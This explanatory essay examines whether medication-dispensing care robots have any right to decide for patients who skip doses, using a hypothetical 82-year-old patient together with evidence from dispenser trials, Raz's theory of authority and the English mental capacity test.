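# Authority of care robots over medical decisions and patients who do not take their treatment

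## What care robots do with medicines today

A care robot is a physical machine that helps care for a patient at home, in a care home or in hospital. The term covers talking pill dispensers, wheeled robots with a gripper, and the humanoids that engineers hope to bring into homes. Handing out medicines suits such machines because it is repetitive, follows a schedule and takes a great deal of staff time. Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues note in *Effect of robot for medication management* (2023) that home care staff in Finland may visit a client up to five times a day to give tablets, and that for many older clients the tablets are the only reason for the visit.

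A nurse who hands over a tablet can also notice that the patient looks unwell, listen to an objection and ring the doctor. When a machine hands over the tablet, someone has to decide in advance what should happen if the patient ignores it or says no, including how far the machine may press, whom it may tell, and whether it may ever change or withhold a treatment. These questions of authority depend partly on what current machines can do.

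Much of the research on care robots and medicines concerns adherence, the extent to which a patient follows a treatment agreed with a clinician. The older term, "compliance", referred only to whether patients did as they were told, not whether they had agreed to the treatment. Non-adherence includes both forgetting to take a medicine and choosing not to. *User Perception of Automated Dose Dispensed Medicine in Home Care* (Mertz, Tornbjerg and Nøhr, 2021) cites a World Health Organization estimate that half of people with chronic diseases do not take their medicines as recommended.

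Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is 82 and lives at home, where a robot dispenses her tablets. She refuses the evening blood-pressure tablet because it makes her dizzy, and the robot has recorded two missed doses.

### Reminding, dispensing, observing, reporting, conversing

Many care robots do no more with medicines than remind people to take them. Barcelona has placed 600 social robots in homes and care centres, and TechRider's *Roboți dansatori oferă companie vârstnicilor din Barcelona* describes a 67-year-old user who gets a daily reminder to take her medicines. In New Hampshire, a university laboratory is testing a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 with Brian Marquis, who has dementia after a brain injury. His care protocol includes reminders for medicines, meals, exercise and washing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026). The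 Dutch Robot Maatje does similar work for adults with autism. IO+'s *Deploying a care robot gives staff more room for guidance* (2026) reports that its success depends heavily on carers, who must program the tasks and wording for each client.

A dispenser holds medicines and releases each dose at a set time. Medherent, the dispenser in *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness* (2026), is a small vending machine that hangs on a wall in the patient's home. Pharmacy staff load it with 14 to 30 days of tablets in packets, and the patient has a two-hour window to collect each dose.

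An ordinary dispenser records that a packet has left the machine, but not whether the patient took the tablet, so some designers add cameras. In *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, Basapur, Gellman and colleagues (2026) tested one such device, the HomeCare System, on people with early dementia. It checks the user's face before releasing a dose, then films the user swallowing it.

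Many machines also pass on what they record. Medherent sends alerts about missed doses. *Medication adherence in older adults with chronic diseases* (2026) describes a Spanish voice assistant, without a dispenser, that logs each day's doses and phones relatives or carers when one is forgotten. Who receives these messages matters to someone like Ruth, who may not mind a nurse knowing about the tablet but may mind very much if her daughter does.

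Conversation is the newest function and so far the least medical. WORLD's *A robot for grandma* describes a resident of an Ohio retirement community who talked with a robot called Navi about religion and politics for more than an hour. It also reports that Washington state will pay for ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion, for eligible people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. A robot that can talk could at least ask Ruth why she left the tablet, while a plain dispenser has no way to record her answer.

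### From prescription to swallowed tablet

In Nordic home care, several people handle a dose before it reaches the dispenser. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2024) summarises the process in one Swedish municipality. A physician enters the prescription, and a pharmacist uses it to prepare sachets, each with all the tablets for one time of day. A nurse, or a home care worker delegated by the nurse, puts the sachets into the dispenser and enters the details in its software. The nurse can then monitor the dispenser remotely.

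The Finnish robot that Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues studied holds two weeks of single-dose bags. At the set hour it gives spoken instructions, sounds and written messages on a screen. If the client does not take the dose after these reminders, the robot locks, and only home care staff can open it. For *Health professionals' experiences with the implementation of a digital medication dispenser*, Kleiven, Ljunggren and Solbjør (2020) interviewed 26 professionals in five Norwegian municipalities. The dispenser used there opens and sounds an alarm. If nobody removes the medicine in time, the home care centre receives a notice and a professional rings the user to find out why.

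Norwegian law makes nurses responsible for correct medication, with or without a machine. But Kleiven and colleagues found that, with the machine, taking out the dose and swallowing it became the user's own task. Some of the professionals disliked this at first. One nurse warned that staff might stop paying attention because they expected an alert, and that the battery would be flat one day.

Ruth's doctor chose the drug and the dose, a pharmacy packed it, a nurse loaded it, and a timer released it. Ruth decides whether to swallow it. The robot follows settings that people chose beforehand for the hour, the length of the wait, the lock, and where to send the alert. Software that renews prescriptions also exists, but it is a separate development.

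One weakness of the chain is that prescription changes are slow to reach medicines that are already packed. The Norwegian services used pre-packed bags before they had digital dispensers, and a change reached those bags only with the next delivery unless a nurse altered them by hand, which had led to mistakes. Mertz and colleagues cite an earlier Finnish review of automated dose dispensing that raised a similar concern. In its controlled studies, patients with machine-packed doses had more inappropriate drug use than patients with ordinary packets. The reviewers suspected that treatment tended to continue unchanged, and they wanted doctors to review these patients' medicines more often. If Ruth's doctor agrees tomorrow to stop her evening tablet, the machine may still hold a fortnight's supply.

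In July 2026 the Croatian news site tportal reported on a 23-million-euro project for 40 hospitals that uses robots for unit-dose dispensing, in which the pharmacy prepares each patient's doses individually. A doctor on the ward prescribes electronically, and a robot in the hospital pharmacy prepares the patient's medicines for the next 24 hours. In Pula the robot cuts up blister packs, bags the single doses and labels them. At Dubrava hospital in Zagreb, pharmacists use the time they save to check the prescribed therapy for errors. A nurse makes the final check before the patient gets the medicine. The head of the Pula pharmacy told reporters that the nurses' workload had eased but her own department's had grown, because the robot needs so much preparation.

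Hospital delivery robots also have a narrow role. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* (2022) describes one that pharmacy staff load and nurses unload, and that does not carry controlled drugs or medicines for immediate use.

In the Croatian ward, a nurse handles every dose between the machine and the patient, but in Nordic home care, two weeks may have passed since anyone handled the tablet that Ruth refuses.

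### A trial in Finnish home care

The 2021 trial by Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues provides the clearest measurements of how staff visits change when the robot is introduced. They followed 64 clients who received the robot and 46 in a part of the region that had not introduced it. The clients' mean age was 79. Staff filled in a form at every weekday visit that involved medicines, before the robot arrived and again one and two months later.

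| | Before | 1 month | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in five days, robot group | 878 | 93 | 66 |
| Visits in five days, comparison group | 670 | 668 | 668 |
| Mean minutes on medicines, robot group | 6.5 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Mean minutes on medicines, comparison group | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Minutes adjusted for visits per day, robot group | 54.2 | 40.8 | 34.9 |
| Minutes adjusted for visits per day, comparison group | 75.2 | 65.0 | 74.3 |

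Visits fell by more than 90 percent, which is unsurprising because their purpose was to hand over tablets. Unadjusted working time more than doubled, so Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues write that total working time rose. But they base their conclusion on an adjusted estimate, which allows for the number of visits per day and fell by 19 minutes.

The puzzle probably comes from a mislabelled figure. The paper presents the unadjusted figure as minutes per client over five days, but a client in the robot group had almost 14 visits in the first week, which would leave about half a minute for each. If the figure is actually minutes per visit, multiplying it by the comparison group's visits per client gives totals within a few tenths of a minute of the adjusted ones. The same calculation for the robot group gives a fall from about 89 minutes per client to about 17. This is an inference from the published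 totals, but it suggests that staff made far fewer visits, that each visit took longer because they had to load the robot and teach its use, and that the time saved was greater than the headline figure.

The design is weak in other respects. Clients got the robot according to where they lived, and only if staff thought they could manage it. Staff did not propose it to people with memory disorders or poor eyesight. The follow-up lasted two months, the researchers registered the trial two years after collecting the data, and they did not measure adherence. Cutting visits from nearly three per weekday to about one per working week also removes most of the chances for somebody to see Ruth steady herself on the furniture.

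### What the reviews found

The wider literature is thinner than the number of devices suggests. Of the 56 papers that Gargioni and colleagues reviewed, 35 present only a design or a very early prototype, and eight study commercial products. In one of those eight, 58 patients used a dispenser at home for six months and took 98 percent of their doses on average, the most impressive adherence figure in the review. Gargioni and colleagues mention no comparison group, so some of those patients may have done nearly as well with an ordinary pillbox.

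A randomised trial in Parkinson's disease compared a medicine dispenser with regular care, starting with 36 patients in the dispenser group and 51 in regular care. Physical disability improved among the older and more severely ill users of the dispenser, and the other patients showed no significant difference. Many measurements were missing at three months, and the patients in regular care may have taken their medicines more carefully because they were in a study.

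Salmensuu, Hyttinen-Huotari and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults*, asked whether dispensers improve health, costs or the experience of care. They deliberately excluded adherence because they saw it only as a step towards those results. Across 25 studies, they found no strong evidence of any benefit, but moderate evidence of lower blood pressure and better long-term blood sugar. The blood-pressure trials tested special packaging, such as cards with a blister for each dose, and no robot, so they don't show that a robot would help Ruth. No study examined the effect on professionals or whether some groups benefit less than others. In one trial of electronic monitoring, six participants dropped out because they felt too closely watched.

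Mertz and colleagues found that users were generally satisfied with the machines across 11 publications, but they pooled home robots with sachets that a machine packs elsewhere. The largest survey they included was, judging by its title, about machine-packed doses. In it, 93 percent of 1,465 Swedish respondents said the system helped them take the correct dose. A Dutch study found that 30 percent of patients about to start using such packs were poor candidates, who said they could still manage their medicines themselves. In Danish interviews, seven of nine users did not follow their regimen. Their reasons included fear of dependence on the drugs and a lack of motivation, which better packing does not address.

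Newer work has not filled the gap. *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases* (2026) covers 19 randomised trials, of which five reported adherence. In one, adherence improved in 39 percent of people who used a phone app, against 12.8 percent of controls. The other four tested text messages, a reminder with a sensor, a decision-support tool and a pharmacist's programme with AI support, so the five trials provide little evidence about dispensing robots. Ghanem, Baby and colleagues (2025), in *Compassion Fatigue, Satisfaction and Automated Medication Dispenser*, tested a dispenser in the homes of only seven pairs of patients and family carers, and found no significant change in the carers' difficulties with medicines over three months.

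In a study by Basapur and colleagues, all 35 pairs got the camera-equipped dispenser to release a dose. Users rated its usability at 70.2 out of 100, just above the target of 68. But the device's maker helped run the study, which took place in a clinic where the patients pretended to swallow vitamin C.

New studies may give fuller answers. UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) announces a trial with people who have cognitive impairment, the group that the Finnish staff did not choose. In Texas, UTMB (2026) is recruiting older adults to use ElliQ for reminders and check-ins. Medicine robots are already part of home care in Päijät-Häme, a Finnish region of some 200,000 people, according to *Sustainability of Digital Home Care and Health Care Services* (2025).

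### Four principles and Ruth's tablet

Even excellent adherence figures would not settle what should happen to Ruth. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (Beauchamp and Childress, 1979) sets out four principles that doctors and nurses commonly apply to such cases. Respect for autonomy means that patients who are able to make a decision may do so, even if they refuse what others think good for them. Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good, which here favours the tablet because untreated high blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm, which matters here because a dizzy woman of 82 can fall and break a hip. Justice is the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, such as who gets a nurse's visit and who gets a machine so that the nurse can go elsewhere.

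Beauchamp and Childress give the principles no fixed order, so someone has to weigh them in each case. In Ruth's case this might be easy, because her doctor could lower the dose, change the time or try a different drug, and she might then take it willingly. But the doctor would need to know about her dizziness, and the robot recorded the two missed doses but not the reason for them.

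## Competence, influence and the right to decide

Ruth's robot probably keeps a better record of her medicines than she does. It stores the name, dose and hour of every tablet, and it does not confuse one day with another. But a good record is not enough to show that Ruth ought to follow the robot's instructions, even about her tablets. A designer who infers that she should is treating competence, the ability to do a task well, as if it gave the robot authority, which is a right.

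### Power, influence and three kinds of authority

Power is the ability to bring something about, with or without anyone's agreement. The dispenser in the Finnish trial has power over a dose, because the client cannot open it once it locks. Influence works through a person's own choices. A robot influences Ruth when it sounds an alarm, uses a kindly voice or repeats itself every ten minutes. She may swallow the tablet at the fifth reminder just to get some quiet. The robot has then changed what she did, but this does not show that it had any right to decide whether she should take it.

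A source has epistemic authority when others have good reason to believe its statements. If Ruth is sure that she has not had her morning tablets, but the screen shows that the machine dispensed the packet at 8.05, she should probably believe the screen about the packet. She has less reason to believe it about whether she swallowed the tablets, unless the machine also films her taking them. The machine has no epistemic authority on the cause of her dizziness, because it has no information about that.

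Practical authority is the right to decide what is to be done, where the decision itself gives others a reason to comply. An umpire has this authority, so a batter who is given out must leave the field even if she thinks the call was wrong. By contrast, a leaflet's advice to take a tablet with food gives Ruth a reason to do so only if food protects her stomach. If the robot had practical authority over the evening dose, its instruction would give Ruth a reason to take the tablet beyond any benefit to her blood pressure.

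Delegated authority is a limited right to decide, granted by someone who has that right and can take it back. A nurse who sets the dispenser to release tablets at eight and stop at ten has delegated a small decision about timing. But nobody can delegate a right they do not have, so a robot that acts for clinicians can have no more authority over Ruth than the clinicians do.

Clinicians have less authority to decide on treatment than people often suppose. Australian Emergency Law's *latest decision on refusing medical treatment reviewing the principles* (2018) discusses a ruling that a person with decision-making capacity can refuse a treatment even if it is medically necessary. This right does not extend to demanding a particular treatment. Troke (2025), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Medical Treatment Decisions*, recounts the English case of a Mr Burke, who wanted to be sure of receiving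 food and water by tube if he came to need them. He challenged guidance from the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, that left this decision to doctors. The High Court agreed with him, but the Court of Appeal reversed its judgment, holding that self-determination does not entitle a patient to insist on a particular treatment regardless of its nature.

Under these rulings, the doctor decides what to offer and a capable patient decides whether to accept it. Ruth can therefore refuse this tablet, but she cannot require the doctor or the robot to supply a stronger one.

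### Rightful authority and accepted authority

Legitimacy is whether a claim to decide is rightful, while perceived legitimacy is whether people accept the claim. A man in a stolen white coat may get patients to take tablets he has no right to give out. Conversely, when a dispenser holds back a second dose of a strong painkiller for six hours on a doctor's instructions, the user may consider it outrageous even though the doctor was entitled to set the limit.

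Experiments on how competent a robot seems can show how readily people accept its claims, but not whether those claims are rightful. Acceptance can also depend on more than the quality of what people receive. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, cites research in which patients rated replies written by AI as highly empathetic, then lost trust when they learned that a machine had written them, although the replies had not changed.

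### Raz's account

The best-known account that links authority to competence comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He calls his answer the service conception, because it treats authorities as serving the people whom they direct. Someone has legitimate authority over a person in a given matter if two conditions hold:

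- The normal justification condition: the person would act better on the reasons she already has if she set out to follow the authority's directives than if she did not.
- The independence condition: in this matter, it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.

A mountain guide can meet both conditions. Climbers already have reason to avoid avalanches, the guide can recognise dangerous snow, and most climbers care more about surviving than about choosing their own route. A gifted matchmaker might meet only the normal justification condition. Even if she picks better husbands than women pick for themselves, most people think it matters more that women make this choice themselves.

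Raz's earlier book, *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), contains two further claims that are important for robots. Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Under the pre-emption thesis, the directive then replaces those reasons in their deliberation, so they do not weigh them again. Raz gives the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the merits of each side. They can then reasonably act on his decision and stop arguing about the merits, because he has already taken them into account.

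Raz acknowledges that many readers found his account too thin. One critic, the philosopher Stephen Darwall, denies that better results can create authority. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, call his alternative "second-personal" because it concerns what one person may demand of another. On Darwall's view, someone with authority has the standing to make a demand and to hold the other person to account for ignoring it. A retired accountant may know how Ruth should invest her savings, and she may be foolish to ignore him, but she does him no wrong if she does. Star and Delmas start from a simpler definition than Raz or Darwall, treating practical authority as normative authority over action rather than belief.

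If Darwall is right, competence cannot give the robot authority, because Ruth does not wrong a machine by leaving a tablet in its tray. Raz's account is more favourable to the robot, which makes it a better test of how far competence can support the robot's authority.

### An argument for obeying the robot

On Raz's account, the case for the robot's authority over the evening tablet has four premises:

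1. The robot has better information about Ruth's regimen than she has.
2. Ruth's health will therefore be better if she follows the robot than if she follows her own judgement.
3. In decisions about her tablets, health is what Ruth has most reason to pursue.
4. It matters more that this decision is right than that Ruth makes it herself.

If all four are true, the robot meets both of Raz's conditions, and Ruth should comply. They may well be true for some patients and some decisions. Someone who takes nine tablets a day and has forgotten which ones to take with food will do better by following the robot's schedule than by guessing, and gains little from working it out alone.

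The robot tells Ruth to take her evening tablet on the basis of her stored prescription and the time. The prescription may be two weeks out of date if her doctor has changed it since the last delivery, and the robot has no record of her dizziness. An arbitrator's decision can replace the reasons on both sides because the arbitrator has weighed them, but nobody has weighed Ruth's dizziness. The robot's instruction is therefore defective under the dependence thesis, and it gives her no reason to disregard the dizziness.

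A better robot would ask the patient why she was refusing the drug. It might record her dizziness and compare it with the drug's known side effects, perhaps more thoroughly than a nurse with only ten minutes. This would remove much of the difficulty. If a woman of 82 reports dizziness, a well-designed robot ought to contact her doctor before urging her to take another dose.

Better information about the regimen also does not guarantee better health. Blood-pressure drugs prevent strokes across large groups of patients, but Raz's condition concerns the particular person who is to obey. In *The Morality of Freedom* he gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety even though other people are. Ruth lacks that expertise, but only she feels dizzy after the tablet. The evidence on dispensers gives little support to the robot's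 authority, since Salmensuu and colleagues found no strong evidence that dispensers improve health.

The reasons for buying a robot also matter. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) distinguishes strategic delegation, handing over a task because someone or something else will do it better, from economic delegation, handing it over to save resources. People usually call a plumber for strategic reasons and hire a cleaner for economic ones. The visits saved in Finland are a good economic reason for a health service short of nurses to use a robot. But they give Ruth no reason to obey the robot, because saving a nurse's time does not mean that obeying it would help Ruth act better on her own reasons.

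Ruth would also need some way to know that the robot deserved to be followed. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* explains that, in Raz's theory, people must be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this requirement, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. The practical worry is still reasonable, because a user at home cannot easily check whether the stored prescription is current or whether the software has a fault, and the robot's fluent speech does not help her find out.

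### Whose values the recommendation contains

The premise that health comes first has drawn the most debate. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examines IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Watson extracted details from a patient's record for the doctor to verify, then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer returning. A patient who would accept a shorter life to avoid months of vomiting would rank them differently. McDougall argues that if such value judgements are fixed and hidden in the software, medicine risks a return to paternalism, in which doctors decided what was good for patients. She wants "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's aims.

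The objection applies to a blood-pressure tablet as well as to chemotherapy. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tablet lowers Ruth's risk of a stroke over five years from 10 to 7 percent, but the dizziness it causes raises her risk of a broken hip from 6 to 9 percent. Even if a robot had both figures exactly right, they would not settle whether she should take it. Ruth may want the tablet if she watched her husband die of a stroke, but she may not if she most dreads a fall that puts her in a care home. Setting a dispenser to count every swallowed dose as a success puts preventing a stroke ahead of avoiding a fall, though whoever chose the setting may not have noticed this.

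Di Nucci and colleagues reply that Watson supported decisions but did not make them. In theory, authority stayed with the clinician and the patient, who could reject the whole list. This is a fair point about the cancer clinic, but they concede that the boundary between supporting a decision and making one is unstable. Watson supported doctors partly by producing a solution itself, and a hospital could gradually give its list more weight until the software was in effect choosing the treatment. The boundary is even weaker in Ruth's home. An oncologist reads Watson's list before the patient hears of it, but no clinician checks the robot's instruction before it tells Ruth to take her tablet.

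A more ambitious reply is that software could learn from the records of very large numbers of patients to fit treatment to individuals better than doctors do. This can be tested. Researchers already assess decision aids, such as leaflets and videos that help patients choose between treatments, by checking whether patients' choices match their stated values, and they could check a robot's choices in the same way.

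Watson's developers could point only to much weaker evidence. Di Nucci and colleagues describe two early studies that measured how often Watson agreed with cancer specialists. In India, they agreed on 96.4 percent of lung cancer cases, 92.7 percent of rectal cancer cases and 81 percent of colon cancer cases. In Thailand, the overall figure was 83 percent. IBM funded the Indian study, and some of its employees co-authored the Thai one. Both studies counted a case as agreement if the specialists' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber sections. This measure is generous, but it is also biased against Watson, because any case in which Watson's recommendation was better would count as a failure. It therefore cannot show that Watson outperformed doctors, which strategic delegation would require. It also does not show that either Watson's options or the specialists' choices suited the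 patients.

The strongest reply to McDougall is that human doctors hide their values too. Some of the Thai disagreements arose because local specialists preferred guidelines from outside the United States, and a patient might not have known that guidelines differ. A doctor who fears strokes more than falls may never say so. Software at least has settings that someone can inspect and change. But a manufacturer's default affects everyone who owns the device, not just one doctor's patients.

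McDougall can accept most of this, since she objects to fixed and hidden values, whoever holds them, and thinks that well-designed AI could help patients and doctors decide together. But a value-flexible robot would be a poor candidate for authority over Ruth, because it would have to ask her what she most wanted to avoid and base its recommendation on her answer. If she said that she feared a fall more than a stroke, the robot would no longer have a basis for telling her to give priority to preventing a stroke.

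### When deciding for oneself matters more

A defender of robot authority could imagine a robot that no longer needed to ask Ruth what she wants. After years of conversation, its predictions might match what she would choose on a clear-headed morning better than her own choices do late in the evening, when she is tired. This robot would meet the normal justification condition, even for decisions that depend on her values. Only the independence condition would then count against its authority.

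Courts value a patient's choice of treatment partly because it is the patient's own. In a judgment that Australian Emergency Law quotes, the English judge Peter Jackson described making one's own choices as part of being human. If he is right, even a perfect prediction would not replace asking Ruth. She has to live with the drug's effects on her body, and a correct decision made without her would still deprive her of the chance to choose.

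A patient who tells her doctor "You decide" is using her right to decide, and she can take the decision back. This holds even if many patients do not want to choose and may be glad to say the same to a machine. Ruth could tell the robot to keep nagging her on evenings when she can't be bothered, and then tell it to stop. The robot would hold authority delegated by Ruth for as long as she was content with the arrangement.

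Raz provides no scale for how much it matters to decide for oneself, so people may disagree about where the independence condition applies. It has much more force on whether to accept a drug that makes one dizzy than on which tablets belong in the morning packet, a chore that most people would happily give away. The argument for obeying the robot looks stronger than it is because it treats these as one decision about "medicines".

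### Answering for a decision

If Ruth's nurse gives her the wrong tablet, Ruth can demand an explanation, and the nurse can apologise, lose her job or change how she works. Kimani objects that AI systems cannot be held accountable in this way when their errors cause harm, and that this undermines the trust that care depends on. She adds that the blame remains, and uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere. A nurse might load the right packets and still face an angry family because a software update had changed the hour of the dose.

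Raz's two conditions do not include accountability, so a follower of Raz could deny that an authority must be able to answer for itself. A better reply is that someone else can answer for it. Drivers stop at a red light, although nobody can reprimand a traffic light, because a public body installed it and can be made to explain the timing. Human medicine is similar, since the doctor who chose Ruth's tablet may have been a temporary one she never met, and in a large hospital it can take months to find out who decided what.

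This reply works for delegated authority if there is such a person. Kimani doubts that there is, arguing that when designers, operators and institutions all share responsibility for a robot, no one in particular treats the patient's need as their own concern. She also reports the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that a system is trustworthy only if we can say how it works and who is responsible for the way it works. Good software may be able to show Ruth why it sounded the alarm, but it cannot be the person responsible, and giving her a list of five organisations would help little more. A health service that delegates a decision to a robot should therefore name one person who will hear Ruth's complaint and can change the setting. Who pays compensation after an injury is a separate legal matter.

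The traffic light example also shows how narrow the reply is. A traffic light gives all drivers the same instruction, and the people who set it don't need to know anything about them, whereas the right instruction for Ruth depends on how she has been feeling since Tuesday.

### Operational and moral competence

Kimani's other objection comes from care ethics, which judges care by the relationship in which one person meets another's needs. She uses the political theorist Joan Tronto's four phases of care. In Ruth's case, a nurse would notice that she is steadying herself on the furniture (attentiveness), take it on herself to help (responsibility), help well (competence), and watch how Ruth responds (responsiveness). Kimani argues that machines turn these phases into sensing, oversight, optimisation and adaptive feedback, and that a robot's competence is "operational rather than moral".

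Her example is a system that dispenses the right drug at the right dose but cannot tell whether the patient is well enough to take it. The patient may be more confused than yesterday, or something may seem wrong that the data do not yet show. Better sensors would not fully resolve her objection, because she thinks a machine can recognise only patterns within the limits of its training. She also describes how pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen through the skin, overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin because manufacturers validated them mainly on lighter skin. Staff who trust the reading may not notice that a patient is getting dangerously worse.

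Part of Kimani's claim is about what machines can do, but her paper is a conceptual analysis and tests no robot. Doctors also rely on learned patterns, and conversational software can already respond sensibly to complaints that nobody scripted. The oximeter example counts against humans as well, since the bedside staff trusted a faulty instrument and did not see what it had missed. The rest of her claim is moral, and better sensors would not refute it. She holds that a nurse can be moved or troubled by what she sees in Ruth, while a robot can register distress but cannot be affected by it.

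Kimani grants that machines do not tire or have bad moods, and that they follow guidelines consistently. A defender of robots can add that the fair comparison is with the nurse who actually comes, who may have twelve more visits to make and may put the tablet in Ruth's hand without looking up. Operational competence may be worth a good deal to a patient who would otherwise get that visit or none.

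But this dispute concerns the quality of care. Even the most attentive nurse has no right to make Ruth swallow a tablet, so moral competence, like technical competence, does not bring a right to be obeyed. Kimani's argument is more useful as a guide to delegation. A health service can safely give a robot tasks that depend little on noticing how the patient is, such as releasing a packet at eight o'clock. It should be much slower to let the robot judge whether the patient is well enough for the dose.

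### What a robot may still settle

The argument for obedience fails, but the robot keeps most of its epistemic authority. If its record is accurate and current, Ruth has good reason to believe it about which tablet is which and when the last packet came out, and would be unwise to trust a hazy memory instead. The robot may deserve the same trust about a drug's known side effects if its source is sound and someone keeps it up to date. It loses this authority on any point where the record does not reflect a change in the prescription.

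The robot may also hold delegated authority over small matters that Ruth's clinicians are entitled to control. They can let it set the times when it releases her tablets, within limits, or refuse a second packet when it has already released the first. If Ruth forgets that she has had her morning tablets and asks for more, the robot can rightly withhold them, since patients are not entitled to every treatment they ask for. But it has no authority to overrule her refusal of the evening tablet, because her doctor and nurse never had that authority and so could not delegate it.

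## Forgetting, refusing and being unable to decide

The robot recorded "dose released, dose not taken" on both evenings that Ruth missed her dose. It would have recorded the same thing if she had fallen asleep in her chair or could not open the packet. A missed dose has at least five possible explanations, and a response that suits one may do harm if the cause is another.

### Five explanations of a missed dose

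Reminders work best when a patient forgets. Ruth means to take her tablet but gets absorbed in a television programme and misses the time. A chime may be all she needs, but someone has to decide how late she can safely take a dose, because taking two tablets close together can be worse than missing one.

A patient facing a practical obstacle wants the medicine but cannot take it. Their fingers may be too stiff to open the sachet, or the tablet may be too large to swallow. *Exploring Oral Medication Administration From the Perspective of Older People* (Davies, Watchman and Hoyle, 2026) describes a range of such difficulties in Scottish care homes, where staff carry out medicine rounds under time pressure. Repeating the alarm doesn't help someone who can't swallow the tablet, but a liquid version might.

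A reasoned refusal comes from someone who is able to decide and has decided against the dose. For *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026) interviewed a care worker in Melbourne who remembered a resident prescribed a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water. He sometimes skipped it on days when he was going out because he did not want to spend the outing looking for a toilet. Staff should accept a refusal like this, make sure the resident knows the risk, and perhaps ask the doctor about a later dose on those days.

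A patient who lacks the capacity to decide may refuse in the same words as one who has it. Carers have to find out whether he can make this decision, and if he can't, somebody else must make it in his interests. That person may still conclude that he should not have the tablet.

Finally, the patient may be right that the dose is wrong. One resident told Garratt and colleagues that she had refused tablets from temporary staff because they were not hers. A nurse or robot that kept encouraging her would have been urging her to take someone else's medicine. The only safe response to such a refusal is to stop and compare the tablets with the prescription.

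These reasons can overlap. A man who cannot follow an explanation of his drug may still be right that it makes him ill. It makes sense for carers to check the dose before they question the patient's state of mind, because the check takes a minute and protects patients with and without capacity.

Ruth's refusal is reasoned, and the dose may also be wrong for her. Dizziness after a blood-pressure tablet can mean that her pressure falls too far when she stands up. Her doctor could test for this by measuring her pressure while she is lying down and again after she stands. At her next check-up, her pressure will probably be high because she has skipped her tablets, and a doctor who hasn't been told may raise the dose. The robot's log would prevent that mistake by showing the missed doses, but the doctor would need to know Ruth's reason for skipping them to consider a different drug.

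Human carers often fail to record reasons too. Garratt and colleagues cite earlier research in which between 52 and 99 percent of recorded refusals had no note of how or why they happened. A talking robot could do better by storing Ruth's answer in her own words, if a clinician then read it. She would be free not to answer, since a capable patient does not owe anyone a reason.

### How to test capacity for one decision

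In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions about treatment for adults who may be unable to decide for themselves. Compulsory treatment for mental disorder follows separate rules.

Ruth is presumed to have capacity, and anyone who thinks otherwise must show that it is more likely than not that she lacks it. They must first take all practicable steps to help her decide. That could mean using simple words or pictures, finding her hearing aid, or coming back in the morning when she is less tired.

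If doubt remains, the assessor asks whether Ruth is unable to make this particular decision at the time it has to be made, and whether an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain is the cause. She is unable to decide if she cannot do one or more of the following:

- understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of taking the tablet, refusing it or making no decision
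- retain that information
- use or weigh it in reaching a decision
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means

Suppose Ruth tells her nurse that the tablet is for her blood pressure and that a stroke is more likely without it. She adds that it makes her dizzy and that she fears a broken hip more than a stroke. She has done all four things. She may have forgotten the conversation by breakfast, but holding the information for a short time can be enough. Her doctor may think her choice foolish, but an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide, and neither does age, appearance or a diagnosis such as dementia.

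It would be different if an infection had left Ruth confused and she still insisted that the tablets were buttons from her coat, even after someone had patiently explained them. She would not understand the information, so she would lack capacity for this decision that evening. By Friday, with the infection under control, she might regain it. The Australian trade publication HealthTimes lists illness, infection, changes of medication and delirium (sudden confusion) among the causes of a temporary loss of capacity. It also gives the example of a resident who can choose her meals but struggles to understand a complex treatment. A robot's settings should therefore not contain a permanent entry that Ruth "lacks capacity", which staff might tick at installation and never review.

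The test leaves room for judgement. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that there is no standard procedure for assessing people with Alzheimer's disease, so physicians can differ widely in what they count as capacity.

Turkish guardianship law takes a broader view of the person. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code. Under Article 405, a court places an adult under guardianship if mental illness or deficiency leaves them unable to manage their affairs, in need of continuous care, or a danger to others. Article 408 allows people who cannot manage because of old age, disability or serious illness to request guardianship themselves. Under Article 429, a court can appoint a legal adviser for certain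 transactions, such as loans and gifts, when guardianship would be excessive.

The comparison with England is loose, because these articles concern a person's affairs in general, while the English test here concerns a decision about one tablet. A similar difference has long existed in American usage, and Pope's *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity* separates clinical from legal incapacity. A robot that learned from guardianship rulings would learn about a person's legal status, which is a poor guide to whether she can decide about a tablet tonight.

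### Who decides when the patient cannot

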